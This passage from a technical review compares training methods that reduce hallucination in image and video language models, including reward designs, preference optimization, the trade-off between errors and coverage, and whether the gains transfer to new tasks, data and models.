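| VideoHallucer, before → after | 55.7 → 56.6 | 60.3 → 67.2 | 62.2 → 63.1 |
| Gain | 0.9 | 6.9 | 0.9 |
| EventHallusion, before → after | 66.8 → 72.9 | 72.9 → 75.1 | 72.6 → 73.1 |
| Gain | 6.1 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

The 8-frame scores after training differ slightly from the 56.8% and 73.4% in the main results, but on VideoHallucer the difference is a fifth of the gain.

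The 6.9-point gain is hard to interpret because it appears at only one frame count. When the number of frames doubles again, the trained model loses 4.1 points while the original model keeps improving. From 8 to 64 frames, the advantage of training grew on only two of the six tests and shrank on three, although Quan and colleagues write that it is wider with more frames. On EventHallusion, the original model did as well with 32 frames as the trained model did with 8.

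To rule out leakage, they compared the file names of the training videos with those of all 8,193 videos in the six tests and found no matches. This makes direct reuse unlikely, although it would miss renamed files or another clip from the same recording. The check also didn't cover the videos in the audit. AGQA's questions are about videos from Charades, a collection of everyday activities filmed at home. Charades is also one of the six sources of the training captions, so the large gains in the audit may partly reflect practice on similar videos, or even the same ones.

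### Checking what the caption says

Other methods score the caption's own claims more directly. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate 235-billion-parameter model to split each sampled caption into claims and check each one against the video. The method, CuRe, gives full credit for a true claim that matches the reference, half credit for a true claim that the reference leaves out, and none for a false one. Mentioning the table under the cup would get half credit, whereas Quan's overlap formula gives it none.

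Gao and colleagues also compared different rewards for GRPO, starting from the same fine-tuned model and testing the resulting video descriptions on DREAM-1K. This is their most relevant comparison for fact-by-fact scoring.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 31.4 | 38.8 | 34.7 |
| One score for the whole caption | 36.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 |
| Claim scores without half credit | 42.0 | 36.0 | 38.8 |
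| Full CuRe reward | 48.2 | 36.3 | 41.4 |

Scoring claims made the descriptions much more precise but lowered recall by about two points. The rules for partial credit added 2.6 points of F1 beyond the gain from splitting the caption into claims. Fine-tuning and CuRe together raised the score on EventHallusion's description questions from the original model's 58.9% to 69.5%. The drawback is that running such a large checker on every sampled caption takes a lot of computing power.

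*MVRCap* (2026) instead tests whether a caption has enough information to answer questions about the video. A text-only model answers an average of about 41 questions per video from the caption alone. If the caption reverses the washing and the pouring, a question about their order should get the wrong answer. This ties the reward to the caption, which Quan's order checks do not do. Other rewards penalize captions that contradict a reference caption or are too long.

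On VDC, this method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 43.5% to 49.7%. Fine-tuning alone reached 45.2% and reinforcement learning alone 44.3%, so combining them worked much better. Removing the reward for answering questions lowered the score by 2.6 points, and removing the one for factual accuracy lowered it by 1.8. These scores mix accuracy with completeness, and one can improve without the other. *CapRL++* (2026), which also rewards captions for the questions they can answer, reports the highest recall on its video tests but lower precision, and attributes this to denser captions.

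All of these rewards need outside information about each video. MVRCap and CuRe use captions from Gemini models. CuRe checks claims against the footage but still relies on its reference caption to decide which facts matter.

### The missing comparison with preference pairs

Quan and colleagues do not train a model offline on preference pairs from the same captions, so readers cannot separate the benefit of scoring individual facts from that of sampling new captions during training. One could run this comparison by sampling several captions per video from the fine-tuned model, scoring them with the same three rewards, pairing the best with the worst, and running DPO on the saved pairs.

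Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment with pairs in *video-SALMONN 2*, training a 7-billion-parameter model on video with sound. Before each of six rounds, the latest model wrote two captions per video. GPT-3.5 compared each caption with a list of events from a reference caption and counted the missing and hallucinated events. A caption that misses two of ten listed events and invents one has an error rate of 30%. The caption with the lower rate became the preferred one, and the researchers dropped pairs with similar rates.

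On the paper's own caption test, the rate of missing events fell from 23.3% to 10.0% and the rate of hallucinated events fell from 27.4% to 12.9%. The starting figures are for a model that doesn't process sound, so part of the improvement comes from adding audio and fine-tuning. Answers to questions about videos did not improve in general, and scores on two purely visual tests fell slightly.

Tang and colleagues found that a single round stopped helping after about 1,000 steps. They attribute this to the growing gap between the model and the frozen reference model that generated the captions. This finding supports renewing the pairs. The study also shows that preference pairs, like direct rewards, can incorporate feedback on individual facts, but it does not show which method works better.

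### Rewarding only questions with one right answer

A simpler option is to score answers to multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions instead of captions. *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses about 2,000 such questions about images. The current model writes 16 answers to each question, and software gives 2 points for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The full method, MBPO, combines this online stage with 10,000 offline pairs, whose rejected answers come from images altered to mislead the model.

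| Object HalBench (images), descriptions with an absent object | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.9% | 14.1% |
| Online questions only | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| Offline pairs only | 7.8% | 7.5% |
| Both | 7.5% | 6.4% |

Rewarding short answers reduced hallucinations in full descriptions, even though no description received a reward. The offline pairs helped more, but there were five times as many of them. MBPO's results do not include coverage, so the models may also have named fewer objects.

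In *Taming Hallucinations*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) combine such questions with edited videos. They edit a video, for example to make an object vanish, and ask the model the same multiple-choice question about both versions. As in SymMPO, the correct answer differs between the two. The model samples 16 answers per version and earns a reward for choosing the right option and for following the required format.

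Fine-tuning raised the 7B model's EventHallusion score from 33.5% to 57.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 61.3%. Reinforcement learning helped much more on the researchers' own test, raising the score from 58.7% to 76.8%. The EventHallusion scores are not comparable with Quan's, because the two papers report very different scores for GPT-4o (73.3% and 91.9%).

The choice of training questions also matters. *VideoHallu* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on AI-generated videos of impossible events, such as a shattered watermelon becoming whole again. VideoChat-R1, trained with reinforcement learning on real videos, scored 44.2%, compared with 51.0% for its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Another such model, Video-R1, scored 50.8%. When Li, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on a mixture of questions that included 800 about generated videos, its accuracy improved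 by about 3%.

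## Fewer errors or fewer statements

A model can lower its hallucination rate by recognizing more of what is in an image or video, or by claiming less about it. For the clip with the cup, "A woman is in a kitchen" contains no hallucination, but it leaves out everything that happens. The error rate alone doesn't distinguish the two. Also measuring coverage can help, and it changes the ranking of several methods.

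### Combining errors with coverage

Liu and colleagues, who developed OViP, combine the two measures for AMBER's image descriptions. If $p$ is the percentage of mentioned objects that are really in the image (100 minus CHAIR) and $c$ is the coverage, the combined score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2pc}{p + c}$$

Untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B has a CHAIR of 7.1 and a coverage of 50.0, so its combined score is 2 × 92.9 × 50.0 / 142.9 = 65.01. OPA-DPO, which trains the model on GPT-4V's corrections, has a CHAIR of 2.4 and a coverage of 45.2, so its combined score is 2 × 97.6 × 45.2 / 142.8 = 61.79. This is lower than the untrained model's score, even though OPA-DPO's CHAIR is about a third as high. A harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of the two numbers, so coverage matters most here. With a coverage of 45.2, OPA-DPO would score only 62.3 even if it never mentioned an absent object.

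The table shows more results from the same study, all for LLaVA-1.5-7B on image descriptions. The error rate for Object HalBench is the percentage of answers that mention an object that is not in the image.

| Training | AMBER, CHAIR | AMBER, coverage | AMBER, combined | Object HalBench, error rate | Object HalBench, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 51.4 | 72.4 |
| DPO, offline | 3.7 | 48.9 | 64.9 | 26.6 | 72.0 |
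| mDPO, offline | 3.4 | 48.6 | 64.7 | 25.5 | 73.9 |
| HALVA, offline | 5.7 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 43.4 | 76.0 |
| OPA-DPO, offline | 2.4 | 45.2 | 61.8 | 6.4 | 63.3 |
| RLAIF-V, iterative | 3.1 | 49.8 | 65.8 | 9.4 | 69.8 |
| OViP, one pass | 4.0 | 51.1 | 66.7 | 33.2 | 73.5 |
| OViP, two passes | 4.0 | 51.6 | 67.1 | 29.5 | 74.2 |

OViP does worse than offline DPO on raw errors. After one pass, 33.2% of its Object HalBench answers mention an absent object, compared with 26.6% for offline DPO, and its CHAIR on AMBER is slightly higher. OViP therefore has an advantage in descriptions only when the scoring also counts what an answer leaves out. However, it beats offline DPO on the study's other three hallucination tests, which do not measure coverage.

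Compared with the untrained model, OViP mentions fewer absent objects and slightly more real ones. More caution alone would not produce both changes, so OViP probably makes better use of the image. But offline training can also preserve detail. HALVA, an offline method, has the best combined score on both tests, mostly because it names more real objects.

The raw rates may also be somewhat unfair to detailed answers. Liu and colleagues found that AMBER's software sometimes marks a correct word as a hallucination, such as "vehicles" in one example. More detailed descriptions give it more chances to make this mistake.

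Liu and colleagues go further and argue that omitting an object is itself a form of hallucination, because it in effect treats the object as absent. This stretches the term too far, since a description that doesn't mention a lamp makes no claim about lamps, and no description can mention everything. Omissions can still be serious, as when OPA-DPO's description of one picture leaves out a man, but reporting them separately from hallucinations is clearer.

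### Online methods can lose detail too

When Liu and colleagues trained with plain DPO on answers sampled at every step, coverage stayed above 50, so online sampling does not necessarily reduce detail. Coverage did fall with OSCAR, Chen and colleagues' method, which builds new preference pairs in each round from the model's own judgements and image labels. Over three rounds, OSCAR lowered the 7B model's CHAIR on AMBER from 7.6 to 4.5, but coverage fell from 49.6 to 45.7. By Liu's formula, the combined score would drop from 64.5 to 61.8. The 13B model's coverage fell from 50.9 to 47.6.

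OSCAR's reward makes this unsurprising, because leaving out a real object costs nothing, while mentioning one more object risks the whole-answer score.

But the loss of detail does not explain all of OSCAR's progress. Almost all of the 7B model's drop in coverage came in the first round. In the next two rounds, CHAIR fell from 5.6 to 4.5 while coverage hardly changed, from 46.0 to 45.7. The 13B model regained some coverage after the first round.

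Chen and colleagues write that their method does not compromise "descriptive richness", citing a rise from 32.5 to 34.6 on MM-Vet, a test of general image understanding. Their coverage figures are better evidence, because MM-Vet does not measure how much of an image a description covers. The 13B model's MM-Vet score also fell, from 37.6 to 36.5.

### The case for caution

Yang and colleagues describe models trained with OPA-DPO as slightly conservative. They accept that the models omit some ambiguous details, but argue that avoiding uncertain claims makes answers more credible. Their AMBER results show which stage of training causes these omissions. The combined scores in the table come from applying Liu's formula to their figures.

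| Model and stage | CHAIR | Coverage | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 7.7 | 51.6 | 66.2 |
| 7B, fine-tuned on corrections | 5.6 | 52.8 | 67.7 |
| 7B, fine-tuned, then DPO | 2.2 | 47.9 | 64.3 |
| 13B, untrained | 6.8 | 51.9 | 66.7 |
| 13B, fine-tuned on corrections | 5.2 | 54.1 | 68.9 |
| 13B, fine-tuned, then DPO | 2.4 | 48.3 | 64.6 |

Fine-tuning both reduced errors and added detail. DPO then cut the error rate by more than half but removed more detail than fine-tuning had added. The combined score was better after fine-tuning than after DPO.

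Whether the second step is worthwhile depends on how much harm an invented object does compared with a missing one. If Yang's averages held for an image with ten labelled objects, the untrained 7B model would mention 5.16 real objects and 0.43 absent ones, and the fully trained model would mention 4.79 and 0.11. Training would remove 0.32 invented objects and 0.37 real ones, so it is worthwhile if an invented object does at least 1.1 times as much harm as a missing one. Liu's measurements of the same method give a threshold of 1.8.

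Many uses would meet either threshold. A false statement in a medical report could easily do more harm than a missing detail. The combined score instead gives more weight to missing objects. At the untrained model's level, losing a real object lowers the score about twice as much as adding an invented one. OPA-DPO's low combined score therefore doesn't make it a bad method for users who mainly want to avoid false statements.

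### Why "yes" answers become rarer

POPE's yes-or-no questions about images show the same caution in another form. Yang and colleagues used the adversarial version, with 1,500 questions about objects that are present and 1,500 about objects that are not. For the 7B model, OPA-DPO raised precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) from 89.1% to 95.6%, but accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. These percentages imply the following numbers of "yes" answers:

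| Object in question | Untrained | OPA-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Present (1,500 questions) | 1,194 | 1,025 |
| Absent (1,500 questions) | 146 | 47 |

The trained model wrongly confirms 99 fewer objects, but it also denies 169 more objects that the labels list as present. These figures imply that accuracy fell for positive examples and rose for negative ones, the reverse of what Yang and colleagues write.

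Some of the new denials may be correct, because Neuhaus and Hein found that 9.3% of POPE's "yes" labels were wrong. A fairer test of the model's vision would require a higher probability before the untrained model answers "yes", so that both models are equally cautious, and then compare how many real objects each one confirms. Yang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

Nearly all of this change came from the fine-tuning step, after which the model would have given 1,026 correct and 50 incorrect "yes" answers. But the same step made its descriptions more complete, so a drop in "yes" answers is not by itself evidence that a model will mention less in its descriptions.

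### The same shift in video

On VideoHallucer, a model that answers "no" more often scores higher on hallucination questions and lower on basic ones. The benchmark also measures this tendency directly, as the difference between the percentage of questions a model answers "yes" and the percentage whose correct answer is "yes". *Enhancing Video Representations with Spatiotemporal-Semantic Residual to Mitigate Hallucinations* (2026) uses this measure to study model biases.

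The table uses results from Ding and colleagues for LLaVA-OneVision. The average of the two question types shows whether the model gives more correct answers overall.

| Training | Basic questions | Hallucination questions | Average | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 60.8 | 72.5 | 48.5 |
| DPO | 81.9 | 66.2 | 74.1 | 51.2 |
| VDPO | 75.5 | 67.9 | 71.7 | 51.1 |
| PaMi-VDPO | 82.8 | 69.9 | 76.4 | 53.8 |

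VDPO, which compares the original video with one altered copy, lowered accuracy on basic questions from 84.1% to 75.5%. Average accuracy also fell slightly, but the paired score rose by 2.6 points because the correct answers were spread more evenly over the two question types. Some gains on the paired score can therefore come purely from a change in how often a model says "yes".

Using several altered copies, PaMi-VDPO raised the average by 3.9 points, which a shift towards answering "no" cannot explain. On LongVA, another video model, it lost 4.3 points on basic questions but gained 12.3 on hallucination questions. Ordinary DPO lost 5.4 points on basic questions and gained 5.9 on hallucination questions, so the total number of correct answers barely rose.

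A high score on basic questions can mislead if a system answers "yes" too often. Of the five video systems that Gong and colleagues compared, EVA did best on basic questions (88.3%) and worst on hallucination questions (45.8%). It answered "yes" to roughly 71% of all questions, although "yes" was correct for only half.

Yes-or-no questions do not show how much a model leaves out of a description. *Vript* (2024), a video dataset with a caption test, addressed this early on. It uses a combined score like Liu's because short captions tend to contain fewer hallucinations. On this test, Video-LLaMA had 65.1% precision but only 15.1% recall. *NOAH* (2025) instead reports separate rates for video captions with an invented event and for those that omit an event.

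Separate scores can also show that hallucinations and omissions have both become worse. Gong and colleagues tested systems on ARGUS, a video description benchmark that scores the two separately, with higher scores being worse. Video-R1, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-VL, scored 66.2 for hallucinations and 83.6 for omissions, compared with 51.2 and 81.6 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Ding and colleagues did not use a test of this kind, so it is unclear whether PaMi-VDPO makes video descriptions less complete.

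### Errors that people fail to notice

Counting errors and omissions still treats all errors as equally serious, although some are much harder to notice. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, November 2026), a study of images, calls a hallucination "obvious" if people readily spot it and "elusive" if they often miss it or take a long time to find it. For example, describing a cloudy sky as clear is an obvious hallucination, while calling a boat wooden when the picture hardly shows what it is made of is an elusive one.

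To tell obvious hallucinations from elusive ones, five people judged each item, with a limit of 20 seconds. A hallucination counted as obvious if at least four of the five judged it correctly. It counted as elusive if at most two did, or if three did and the median response took more than 12 seconds. The resulting dataset has 2,728 examples: 1,114 with obvious hallucinations, 715 with elusive ones and 899 with none.

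Their training method, DAPO-V, extends DAPO, a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO. For examples with human judgements, the new reward is

$$R = C - k\,(1 - a)(1 - C)$$

where $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $a$ is the share of people who judged the item correctly, and $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $k = 1$, a wrong answer on an item that only one person in five judged correctly earns −0.8. If all five people were right, a wrong answer earns 0. During training, $k$ rises while the average weighted error is above a set limit and falls when it is below.

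The table shows accuracy on questions about elusive hallucinations.

| Image model | Untrained | DAPO | DAPO-V | Gain over DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 27.94% | 44.49% | 54.21% | 9.72 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.87% | 58.93% | 64.71% | 5.78 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 32.72% | 56.82% | 65.13% | 8.31 points |

On obvious hallucinations, DAPO-V beat DAPO by only 0.3 to 1.4 points, so the extra penalty mostly had the intended effect. But part of the gain may again come from caution. Pang and colleagues included examples without hallucinations to discourage models from rejecting everything, but did not report accuracy on them separately. If the test set has the same mix as the full dataset, the overall scores imply that this accuracy was around 90% for each model before training, between 82% and 90% after DAPO, and between 81% and 87% after DAPO-V. The trained models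 therefore seem to reject more true statements as well as more false ones.

Pang and colleagues also had three versions of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B describe images and selected 100 sentences with hallucinations from each. Ten people judged whether the sentences matched the images, without knowing which version had written them. They detected 70.0% of the untrained model's hallucinations, 60.0% of those from the DAPO model and 77.2% of those from the DAPO-V model. Ordinary reinforcement learning (DAPO) made the model more accurate on the test questions, but people missed more of the errors that remained in its descriptions. The sample is small and covers only one model, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

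## Whether the gains carry over to new tasks, data and models

Papers on hallucination often report that a method generalizes, and they use the word for three different claims:

- Transfer: a finished model also does well on material unlike its training data.
- Retention: the model keeps the abilities that the training did not target.
- Repeatability: the same recipe works again with other data or another base model.

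Transfer, retention and repeatability can each occur without the others. Suppose a developer trains a model on kitchen videos like the clip of the cup. Transfer means the model also makes fewer mistakes about footage of a factory. Retention means it still reads a street sign as well as before. Repeatability means the recipe also improves a different model, or still works when the training videos show factories instead.

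### What happens to other abilities

Liu and colleagues checked retention for OViP with four image tests: TextVQA (text in pictures), RealworldQA (everyday scenes), MMStar (visual reasoning) and CV-Bench (counting, position and depth). They added up the changes in accuracy, so a total of −4 means an average loss of one point per test. The total may not show a loss on one test if accuracy rose on another.

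| Training (image tests, total change in points) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | −8.07 | −1.24 |
| DPO, offline | −3.86 | +0.12 |
| mDPO, offline | −3.05 | −1.12 |
| DPO, iterative | −2.98 | – |
| GRPO, online, two passes | −3.83 | −1.48 |
| OViP, online, one pass | +0.88 | +0.85 |
| OViP, online, two passes | −1.01 | +2.02 |

On the 7B model, OViP did better than every alternative, although its second pass left it slightly below the untrained model. Online sampling alone does not explain the advantage, because GRPO also samples new answers at every step and lost almost as much as offline DPO.

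The comparison between two images is another possible explanation, but mDPO also compares two images and still lost about three points. The combination may be what helps. However, mDPO differs from OViP in other ways, including an extra term that keeps the preferred answer from becoming less likely. When Liu and colleagues added that term to other losses, general ability fell each time.

They also recorded the general scores for their three kinds of rejected image. The total was +0.34 with random crops, −0.88 with images from invented descriptions and +1.44 with images based on the model's own mistakes. The +1.44 should describe the same method as the +0.88 in the main results, so differences of half a point probably mean little.

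With the 13B model, offline DPO lost no points, and after one pass OViP led it by only 0.73 points in total, or less than 0.2 per test. These results therefore don't support the claim that offline preference training generally damages other abilities.

Some published models did much worse in the same comparison, including OPA-DPO, which lost 11.82 points in total on the 7B model and 15.25 on the 13B model. Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, also tested OPA-DPO on two of the same four tests, and found that the 13B model gained 1.4 points on MMStar and lost 0.4 on CV-Bench. If both sets of results are right, nearly all of the 13B model's loss came from TextVQA and RealworldQA. Reading text in images may be especially vulnerable, since the 13B model in *Aligning with Your Own Voice* also lost almost half its score on that skill.

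The two teams' figures for RLAIF-V are harder to reconcile. Nam and Jeong report a drop from 61.9% to 42.4% on CV-Bench alone, while Liu and colleagues found a total loss of only 6.74 points over all four tests. The teams may have scored the answers differently. CV-Bench is multiple-choice, and a model that has learned to reply in full sentences can lose points if the scoring software expects a letter, even if its vision hasn't changed.

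Chen and colleagues also treat OSCAR's MM-Vet scores as evidence that the method improves general multimodal capabilities. The table shows how the scores changed from round to round.

| MM-Vet score (images) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5 | 37.6 |
| Round 1 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| Round 2 | 33.8 | 35.6 |
| Round 3 | 34.6 | 36.5 |

MM-Vet has only 218 questions, so the 7B model's overall gain amounts to fewer than five more correct answers, and the 13B model's loss to between two and three fewer. The self-judging baseline without tree search scored 32.8 and 36.8. OSCAR does not seem to have done serious damage, but these results are not enough to conclude that it made the models more capable.

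Ding and colleagues tested PaMi-VDPO on three general video benchmarks. It raised LLaVA-OneVision's score from 77.8% to 79.7% on NExT-QA and from 64.8% to 66.4% on TempCompass, while the Video-MME score barely changed (58.4% and 58.5%). The NExT-QA gain is 1.9 points over the baseline they measured themselves, but only 0.3 points over the 79.4% they list as the base model's published score. Offline DPO also preserved the model's abilities, changing its scores by +1.4, −0.1 and +0.4 points on the same three tests.

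### Running the recipe again

Ding and colleagues repeated their experiment twice, once with LLaVA-Hound's 17,000 preference examples and once with LongVA as the base model. The table shows the share of VideoHallucer question pairs in which both answers were correct.

| Training (video test) | LLaVA-OneVision, original data | LLaVA-OneVision, LLaVA-Hound data | LongVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5% | 48.5% | 46.8% |
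| DPO | 51.2% | 50.3% | 48.1% |
| PaMi-VDPO | 53.8% | 51.6% | 50.9% |

PaMi-VDPO beat DPO each time, though its lead was half as large with LLaVA-Hound's data as before. Its gain over the untrained model was also smaller, at 3.1 points instead of 5.3, despite the larger number of examples. Ding and colleagues suspect that general test results changed little because LLaVA-OneVision had already been trained on some of the LLaVA-Hound data. Such overlap could also have limited the gains on hallucination, as could the quality of the answers.

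The most encouraging result on LongVA was for descriptions on EventHallusion, where PaMi-VDPO raised the share judged correct from 22.2% to 34.8%, while DPO raised it to 25.9%. DPO scored higher on the yes-or-no questions, with 74.6% against 72.9%. PaMi-VDPO also raised LongVA's general average by 2.1 points, compared with 0.2 for DPO.

Ding and colleagues present this as evidence of robustness across architectures, but the two base models are similar. Both date from 2024 and use a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 language model.

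Nam and Jeong tried a wider range of base models with ViPSy, an image method that works as follows:

1. The model writes eight captions for an image, and an image generator draws a new picture from each.
2. A much larger vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares each new picture with the original and lists the objects they share. It then merges the eight lists into one.
3. The original model describes the image eight times with this list in its prompt.
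4. The larger model picks the description that fits the image best and the one that fits worst, and these become a preference pair for DPO.

The second step is based on the idea that an object really in the image should reappear in most of the new pictures, while an invented one should appear in only a few. All 7,000 pairs exist before training starts, so ViPSy is an offline method that uses the model's own answers. Those answers are not perfectly on-policy, because the model writes its descriptions with the object list but DPO calculates their probabilities without it.

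The next table shows an average of five error rates from Object HalBench and AMBER, followed by average accuracy on three general image tests.

| Base model (images) | Error average | Reduction | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.2 → 3.7 | 85% | 39.5% → 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.5 → 8.2 | 14% | 64.9% → 66.1% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 6.7 → 5.8 | 12% | 48.9% → 50.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7 → 6.8 | 22% | 69.1% → 69.8% |
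| Kimi-VL-A3B | 11.5 → 8.7 | 24% | 58.0% → 59.5% |

The recipe reduced hallucination on all five models without lowering general accuracy, but the reduction was far smaller on the four newer models than on LLaVA-1.5, which dates from 2023. Most of the image experiments on online feedback also used LLaVA-1.5, so their large gains may shrink on newer models too. Quan and colleagues' largest video model likewise gained no more than a point on any test. However, MBPO, which combines online rewards with offline pairs, more than halved the hallucination rate of the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Object HalBench.

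LLaVA-1.5 ends up with the lowest average error in the table, which is odd because it has the lowest general accuracy. It may now describe less, but this is hard to judge because Nam and Jeong's main results leave out coverage.

Their ablations also show why others may have to repeat the whole procedure instead of reusing the preference pairs. LLaVA-1.5's error average fell to 3.7 when it wrote the candidate descriptions itself, but only to between 11.2 and 16.0 when stronger models wrote them. Reused pairs can still help, as RLAIF-V's pairs from OmniLMM did for four other models, but a developer shouldn't count on the full gain.

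None of these reruns shows that a trained model transfers, because each one trains a new set of weights on its own data and then evaluates them on the same tests as before. Training LongVA, for example, doesn't show how the finished LLaVA-OneVision would handle unfamiliar footage. The reruns test whether the method is repeatable, which matters to a developer who plans to train a model, but someone who downloads a finished model depends on transfer.

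### Finished models on unfamiliar material

Every benchmark result involves some transfer, because the test questions are normally new to the model. Benchmarks differ in how closely they resemble the training data.

There is fairly good evidence that the gains carry over to similar tasks and data. ISR-DPO's video model improved almost as much on new video sources as on familiar ones, and Quan and colleagues' training on captions also raised scores on other video tests. OSCAR trained its models on image descriptions, but their accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions also rose, from 72.2% to 75.8% for the 7B model and from 67.9% to 72.4% for the 13B model.

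Improvement in descriptions does not always extend to other kinds of hallucination, though. Nam and Jeong's results for LLaVA-1.5-7B include HallusionBench, the image test with misleading and illusory pictures:

| Training (images) | Object HalBench, descriptions with an absent object | HallusionBench, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 46.8% |
| RLAIF-V, iterative | 8.6% | 35.1% |
| OPA-DPO, offline | 8.6% | 47.9% |
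| ViPSy, offline | 4.0% | 48.1% |

RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO have the same error rate in descriptions, but RLAIF-V lost almost 12 points on HallusionBench. ViPSy removed more than 90% of the faulty descriptions but gained only 1.3 points on that benchmark. Naming the objects in a photograph and answering correctly about a misleading picture seem to be largely separate skills. As with CV-Bench, the answer format may have contributed to RLAIF-V's drop.

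Misleading text is a harder test. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examined five models that other teams had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. The training rewarded correct answers rather than fewer hallucinations, so the results apply to OViP or OSCAR only by analogy.

The researchers used image questions about objects and their positions, and added a caption that supported a randomly chosen wrong option. For example, if a cup stands to the left of a plate, the caption might place it on the right. Accuracy fell substantially. Adding a disclaimer such as "but I could be wrong" reversed some of the drop, and a correct caption raised accuracy above the normal level. The models evidently relied heavily on the text even when the picture contradicted it.

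Zhao and colleagues added "I'm not sure" as an answer option to test whether the models were unsure but had no way to say so. With a misleading caption, the five models chose it in 0.3% to 10% of cases on average, and their accuracy fell slightly. This suggests that the captions misled the models more than they confused them.

The models also showed mixed results when there was no misleading text. Zhao and colleagues compared all five with the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B on five sets of image questions, and their figures show an improvement in only 8 of the 25 comparisons. All five did worse than the original on questions that need several steps of spatial reasoning. VideoChat-R1's performance similarly dropped on the AI-generated videos of VideoHallu.

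Training can make a model less likely to be misled by false captions. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO and added text to 40% of the examples, divided equally between correct captions, false captions, correct openings to the model's reasoning and false openings. They included correct text because, if every caption were false, the model could learn to choose the opposite of what the caption stated. After training, accuracy with misleading captions was close to normal. False openings to the model's reasoning still misled it more than false captions did, although the training included both. The test used the same kind of misleading caption as the training, so it shows transfer to new images but not to new forms of misleading text.

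Commercial models such as o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were less affected, so the weakness is not inherent in the task. They still sometimes produced strange descriptions that made the picture fit the caption, such as one that called a cooler a "bucket".

None of the studies discussed here runs this caption test on a model trained with OViP, OSCAR or PaMi-VDPO. The closest result is PaMi-VDPO's score on EventHallusion, a video benchmark that includes some misleading questions about ordinary events.

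### Video pairs that differ in one detail

A good test of transfer for video would use new footage in which only the detail in question changes. The benchmark from *No Place to Hide*, called VidPair-Halluc, comes close. Its videos come from a procedure called PairFlow:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a story in three sentences with a blank for the key detail, and several ways to fill it. A child might inflate a balloon or pop it.
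2. An image generator draws the opening picture, and an editing model changes the relevant detail while keeping the background.
3. A video generator turns each sentence into a five-second clip that starts from the last frame of the clip before it.
4. Software joins the clips and makes a contrasting video. It can change the story, replace or mask part of it, or play everything in reverse.

Annotators reject pairs in which the background drifts or the difference is unclear. The resulting set has 2,000 videos of 15 seconds each and 11,523 questions. The main score for yes-or-no questions combines two measures. One counts a question only if the model answers it correctly for both videos in a pair, and the other counts a video only if the model answers all its questions correctly.

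| Model (synthetic videos) | Combined yes-or-no score |
|---|---|
| Humans | 74.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 63.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 41.7% |
| R1-OneVision | 35.5% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 31.9% |
| Video-LLaVA | 31.9% |

R1-OneVision and ThinkLite-VL are reasoning models derived from Qwen2.5-VL, and both score well below it on these yes-or-no judgements. The researchers write in a case study that ThinkLite-VL consistently does better than Qwen2.5-VL on them, but their table shows the opposite. ThinkLite-VL does beat Qwen2.5-VL on open-ended descriptions, scoring 48.4% against 45.1%.

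According to its introduction, the paper assesses methods that reduce hallucination, but its results include no model trained on video preference pairs. LLaVA-Hound-DPO, PaMi-VDPO and VistaDPO are all missing, even though the lead researchers also developed VistaDPO. This is unfortunate, because the paper's test pairs measure almost exactly what PaMi-VDPO is supposed to teach. The pairs in which the action changes would be the most informative. The reversed videos resemble the shuffled clips used to train PaMi-VDPO, so success on them would be weaker evidence of transfer.

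None of the studies discussed here measures whether training on short clips with online feedback also reduces hallucination about long videos. The videos in VidPair-Halluc last at most 15 seconds. Video-MME includes recordings of up to an hour, but it is not specific to hallucination, and Ding and colleagues do not break down their results by length.

### Shared images and videos

A test is weaker evidence of transfer if its images also appear in the training data. This is a particular concern for the image studies because many datasets draw on COCO.

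| Method (images) | Source of training images | Tests with COCO images |
|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | LLaVA-150k, which uses COCO images | Object HalBench, POPE |
| ViPSy | Visual Genome, which shares many images with COCO | Object HalBench, part of CV-Bench |
| OViP | Part of RLAIF-V's data, original source not given | Object HalBench, part of CV-Bench |

A common source does not prove that the training and test sets share photographs, but all three teams describe their training data without mentioning any step to remove test images. The names of COCO's subsets are not a reliable guide to overlap, because COCO's organizers redrew the split between training and validation images in 2017. A validation image from the 2014 version may therefore be a training image in the later one. Only comparing individual images would show whether the sets overlap. Liu and colleagues call their four general tests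 "out-of-domain", which is hard to confirm without knowing where OViP's training images come from.

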